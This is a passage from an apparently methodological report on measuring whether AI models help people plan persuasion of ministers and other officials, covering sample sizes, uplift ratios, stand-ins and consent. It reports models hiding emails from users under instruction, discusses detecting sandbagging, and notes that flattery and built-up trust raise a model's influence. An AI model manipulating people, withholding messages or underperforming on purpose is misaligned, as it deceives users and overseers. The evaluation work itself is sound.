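| Same people, ten of each kind, benefit varies (τ = 0.2) | 110 | 28 |

Researchers could feasibly study 110 councillors, but probably not 3,140. However, twenty messages are a lot to read, and by the last one participants may have worked out what the researchers are doing. Spreading the messages over several weeks in random order would help. Caffier and colleagues used an intermediate number, six posts per person. They estimated from simulations that 750 people would give about 85% power to detect a very small effect.

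### Whether the model makes people better planners

A lobbyist would use the model as an assistant, so the last stage tests people using it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. People working alone should have web search and other ordinary tools. The model-only condition shows whether planners add anything to the model's answer, since some may simply copy it.

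As the main measure, Vaccaro and colleagues propose the uplift ratio

U = performance with the model / performance without it

Their review of earlier studies, mostly about biological weapons, lists ratios from 0.94 (slightly worse with the model) to 2.5. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cites in a table a study in which 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as without them.

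The ratio works badly for persuasion. Suppose participants choose a charity 50% of the time with no message, 54% after a message that a person planned alone and 58% after one planned with the model. The same result looks trivial as a ratio of success rates (58/54, or 1.07) and alarming as a ratio of gains over no message (8/4, or 2). If people planning alone achieved no gain, the ratio of gains would be infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has given people a new ability, but here it could easily be chance. They also suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, but the ratio of success rates can't reach 5 if people already succeed more than 20% of the time. Reporting the difference in success rates, here four percentage points, avoids these problems.

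Planners differ in skill, so ten plans by one planner provide less information than ten plans by ten planners. If the outcomes of plans by the same person correlate at 0.05, the required number of plans rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Detecting a difference of 0.2 then takes about 570 plans per condition, or 57 planners writing ten each. This is feasible, since the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, but the test also needs enough people who consent to receive the messages.

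Experts disagree about which mistakes such a study should guard against. Vaccaro and colleagues worry most about missing a real danger and ask for 95% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter significance level for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of 0.05. Without allowing for differences between planners, a study of a 0.2 effect needs about 390 plans per condition by the usual standards. It needs 650 at the higher power, 670 at the stricter significance level and 990 with both. When the result will decide whether a model needs safeguards, missing a real effect seems the worse error, so higher power should take priority if money is short.

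*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes the way people work, instead of pursuing statistical power and testing whether uplift occurred. Recordings of planners at work would help, because they might show, for instance, that the planners used the model only to summarise speeches. But a planner may wrongly believe that the model understood the target, and only the target's choices can show whether it did.

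Planners without the model may also secretly use one at home. If a fifth of them do and benefit fully, a true difference of 0.2 shrinks to 0.16, and the study needs 56% more plans. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest lending participants restricted laptops and letting them admit to cheating afterwards without losing their pay. Planners also need some training with the model, because someone who has never used one may get little from it.

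### Who can stand in for a minister

Few ministers will volunteer for these tests. Duck of Minerva's *Elite Experiments* (2021) argues that experiments on senior officials are easier than many scholars believe, but need careful planning to get the officials on board. Peez recruited 253 US executive staffers for an experiment during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) drew on seven surveys that reached 4,852 foreign policy elites over twenty years, or about 690 per survey. Those numbers are encouraging for a single questionnaire, but participants would have to do much more in a test that sends them twenty messages over several weeks.

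The best evidence on whether other people can stand in for officials is a 2022 comparison by Joshua Kertzer. He collected 26 studies that had run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people, and compared 162 treatment effects. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, only 19 of the effects (12%) differed significantly between the two groups.

The agreement between elites and the public is less impressive than it looks, because two groups will seem to respond alike when a treatment affects neither. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, set aside 23 treatments that were placebos, checks or not political. Of the rest, only 28 clearly affected the public and only 30 clearly affected the elites. The two groups differed significantly on 43% of the treatments that clearly affected the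 public and 63% of those that clearly affected the elites.

Those two percentages probably overstate the gap. Selecting treatments because they had a significant effect on one group favours effects that chance has inflated in that group but not in the other. Guntermann and Lenz consider the numbers too small for strong conclusions. They also found that elites and the public gave similar answers when nobody had tried to influence them, with a correlation of 0.87. In a separate set of five experiments, Bram found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

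None of this research tested whether planning a message from the right profile helps as much with officials as with other people. A small sample of officials could provide a rough check. With 80 officials and 800 members of the public, each receiving ten messages of each kind, researchers could detect a difference of about 0.10 between the benefit with officials and the benefit with the public. If the benefit with the public is itself 0.1, they could detect that the benefit with officials is zero or twice as large, but they could not detect a smaller difference.

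Different stand-ins suit different stages. Former ministers would suit the accuracy and message stages because they have long public records and know the pressures of office, but they make few new public decisions to forecast. Councillors are better for forecasting because they vote often and are seldom famous. Chief executives give plenty of interviews, but researchers should leave them out of the forecasting stage because a forecast of an unannounced decision at a listed company could be worth money to a trader.

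### Why experts shouldn't just grade the plans

Having campaign consultants read and score the plans would be much cheaper. Several of the uplift studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review have graders score attack plans, which nobody can ethically carry out. But graders may reward plans for sounding plausible. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or length. A plan that fits the minister's reputation may also seem clever even if it wouldn't work.

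Researchers can use harmless plans to test how well expert grades predict a plan's effect. Experts could grade the plans before the messages go out, without knowing who or what wrote the plans, and the researchers could then compare the grades with participants' choices. If the grades correlated at 0.2 with the plans' effects, a plan with an above-average grade would have an above-average effect only 56% of the time. A high correlation would make grades more credible for plans that researchers can't deliver.

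### Small choices and large ones

Choosing a charity is different from deciding whether to rescue a bank. A minister facing that decision has advisers, legal duties and a career at risk, and she will probably think harder about it. Zaman and colleagues found that models' manipulation rankings barely carried over even from one laboratory task to another, so results from a charity task may not apply to her decision.

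Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking a safe task against similar tasks before using it as a substitute for a dangerous one. In their main example, performance on the safe task should explain at least 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. A protocol in their appendix would accept a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which would explain only about 6% of the variation. That seems too little for a decision about safeguards.

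Researchers could also vary the stakes within the test. If the right profile gives the same advantage for a $200 donation as for a $1 one, it becomes a little more reasonable to extend the result to larger choices. If the advantage disappears at $200, the small-stakes result is a poor guide to a minister's decisions. Evidence on how conviction affects persuasion suggests that such changes can be large. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), language models argued against people's answers to reasoning questions. The models won agreement 84% of the time in two experiments that ended with questions people were unsure about, but only 42% of the time in a third, which ended with a question that people had answered correctly and with 95% confidence on average. No harmless test can reach the stakes of a real crisis, so some doubt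 about extending the result will remain.

### One decisive success

Someone trying to influence a government may need to succeed only once, so the average effect of profiles on each target can understate their effect on the outcome. Suppose a bill depends on at least one of ten wavering legislators changing sides, and a generic message has a 5% chance with each, independently. The chance that at least one changes sides is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If profiles raise each legislator's chance by one point, to 6%, the chance that at least one changes sides rises by six points, to 46%.

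Very rare successes are harder to study. If a plan works very well on one person in a hundred, researchers need about 300 people for a 95% chance of including at least one such person. They would also have trouble recognising that person, since people sometimes change their minds for other reasons. Testing many plans on each person helps, because someone who responds to nine of ten plans based on their own profile, and to few plans that aren't, is unlikely to have done so by chance.

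A better test is whether the model can predict which people it will influence. A real operator would choose the easiest targets, so the model should pick, say, the 100 of 1,000 participants it rates as easiest to influence. If the profile helps much more with those 100 than with the rest, a small average benefit across all participants would understate the risk. Researchers should specify this comparison before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find some group that responded strongly.

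### Models that refuse or hold back

A model can score badly because it declines the task. In Zaman and colleagues' email experiment, the instructions pressed each model to keep messages about certain subjects from the user. Even when the instructions permitted manipulation, Claude treated those messages no worse than others, while four of the other five models diverted them more often than other messages, by over 25 percentage points. Claude scored zero because it consistently refused, so its score isn't evidence that it was incapable.

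Evaluators should report refusals separately. If a model refuses 40% of requests and its plans gain five percentage points when it complies, the average gain across all requests is three points. The three-point figure describes the product as sold, while the five-point figure is closer to what someone could achieve by getting round the safeguards. Ideally, the developer would also supply a version without the refusal training. It should keep the model unchanged during testing, because one of Paskov and colleagues' experts noticed the same model refusing more often after an update.

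Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect. One possible check uses the fixed menu of 180 plans. A model with no information about a participant should do about as well as random choice. If a model's plans do reliably worse than that, it may be recognising the good plans and avoiding them, although a badly mistaken profile could produce the same result. Evaluators could then present the task as ordinary fundraising and see whether the model's performance improves.

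### The trusted adviser

All four stages assume that a model influences someone by knowing what that person is like. It might instead gain influence by being useful. A minister who has followed a model's advice for a year and found it good may follow it again when it is wrong, even if the model knows nothing about her personality.

Jones and colleagues' last experiment supports part of this objection. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an adviser, either GPT-5 or another person, and learned the right answer after each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer either every time or half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

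| Adviser | Won agreement after a perfect record | After a mixed record |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 55% |
| Another participant | 51% | 45% |

A good record made a large difference for GPT-5 but no clear difference for people. It may not have built much trust, though, because GPT-5 had already won 83% of the disagreements in first conversations. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in models starts high and falls when people see mistakes. In a fairer comparison that balanced true and false claims, agreement rose from 74% in the first conversation to 90% after a perfect record, although the rise was less certain in another analysis.

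But people need to find out about the mistakes. In the experiment with confident participants, those who learned the right answers agreed with a previously helpful model 67% of the time and with a previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. Among those who never learned the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. A finance minister may wait years to find out whether advice on a tax was good, and even then she can't see what would have happened otherwise.

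The questions in these experiments were about subjects such as physics and probability, where deferring to a well-informed source is often sensible. A minister deciding whom to tax has her own interests and allies, so she may defer less. Still, the 35-point gap between a perfect and a mixed record is much larger than the gains from personal information in most of the persuasion experiments. Attempts that opened with flattery also had about 2.5 times the odds of success, and flattering someone takes little knowledge of them.

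The practical response is to add an adviser arm. Some participants would use a model with a good record for several weeks, and others would use it for the first time. In each group, the model would have profiles of half the participants. This would show whether trust matters more than profiling and whether profiles help more once people trust the model. Answering the second question requires detecting a difference between two effects, which takes about four times as many participants as detecting one effect of the same size. The arm would not test whether an adviser can influence the minister by choosing which documents she reads, without ever arguing for anything.

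### Consent, debriefing and what to withhold

Participants can agree to a study without knowing every detail. Jones and colleagues told people in the consent form that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. Caffier and colleagues told their participants afterwards that the posts were fictional but the charities were real, and that the researchers would send the donations.

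Profiling public figures requires additional safeguards. Participants should agree separately to the profile, the forecasts and the messages, and be able to withdraw from any of them and have their data deleted. They should know that some messages over the coming weeks will try to influence a harmless choice, even if knowing this makes them more suspicious and weakens the effect. Staff who open a participant's mail should know this too. Acquaintances who rate a participant must give their own consent, and researchers must not show the participant those ratings, since a frank one could damage a working relationship.

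At the debriefing, participants should learn which messages the planner tailored, what each one was based on, and whether it used another person's profile, without learning whose. They should be able to choose whether to read their own profile, since it may be unflattering, for example by describing them as vain, and it may be wrong.

The researchers should never publish individual profiles, forecasts of pending votes or lists of the people who were easiest to influence. They should also withhold the instructions that produced the most effective plans, because these would help someone with bad intentions. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes keep study plans in restricted repositories and review the methods before data collection begins.

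Secrecy also makes it harder for outside readers to judge a result. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts complained that the reports companies publish with their models often leave out whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week for the task. Readers need that kind of detail, along with the sample sizes, model versions, refusal rates and average effects with their margins of error. Researchers can safely publish all of this because it wouldn't help anyone approach a minister.
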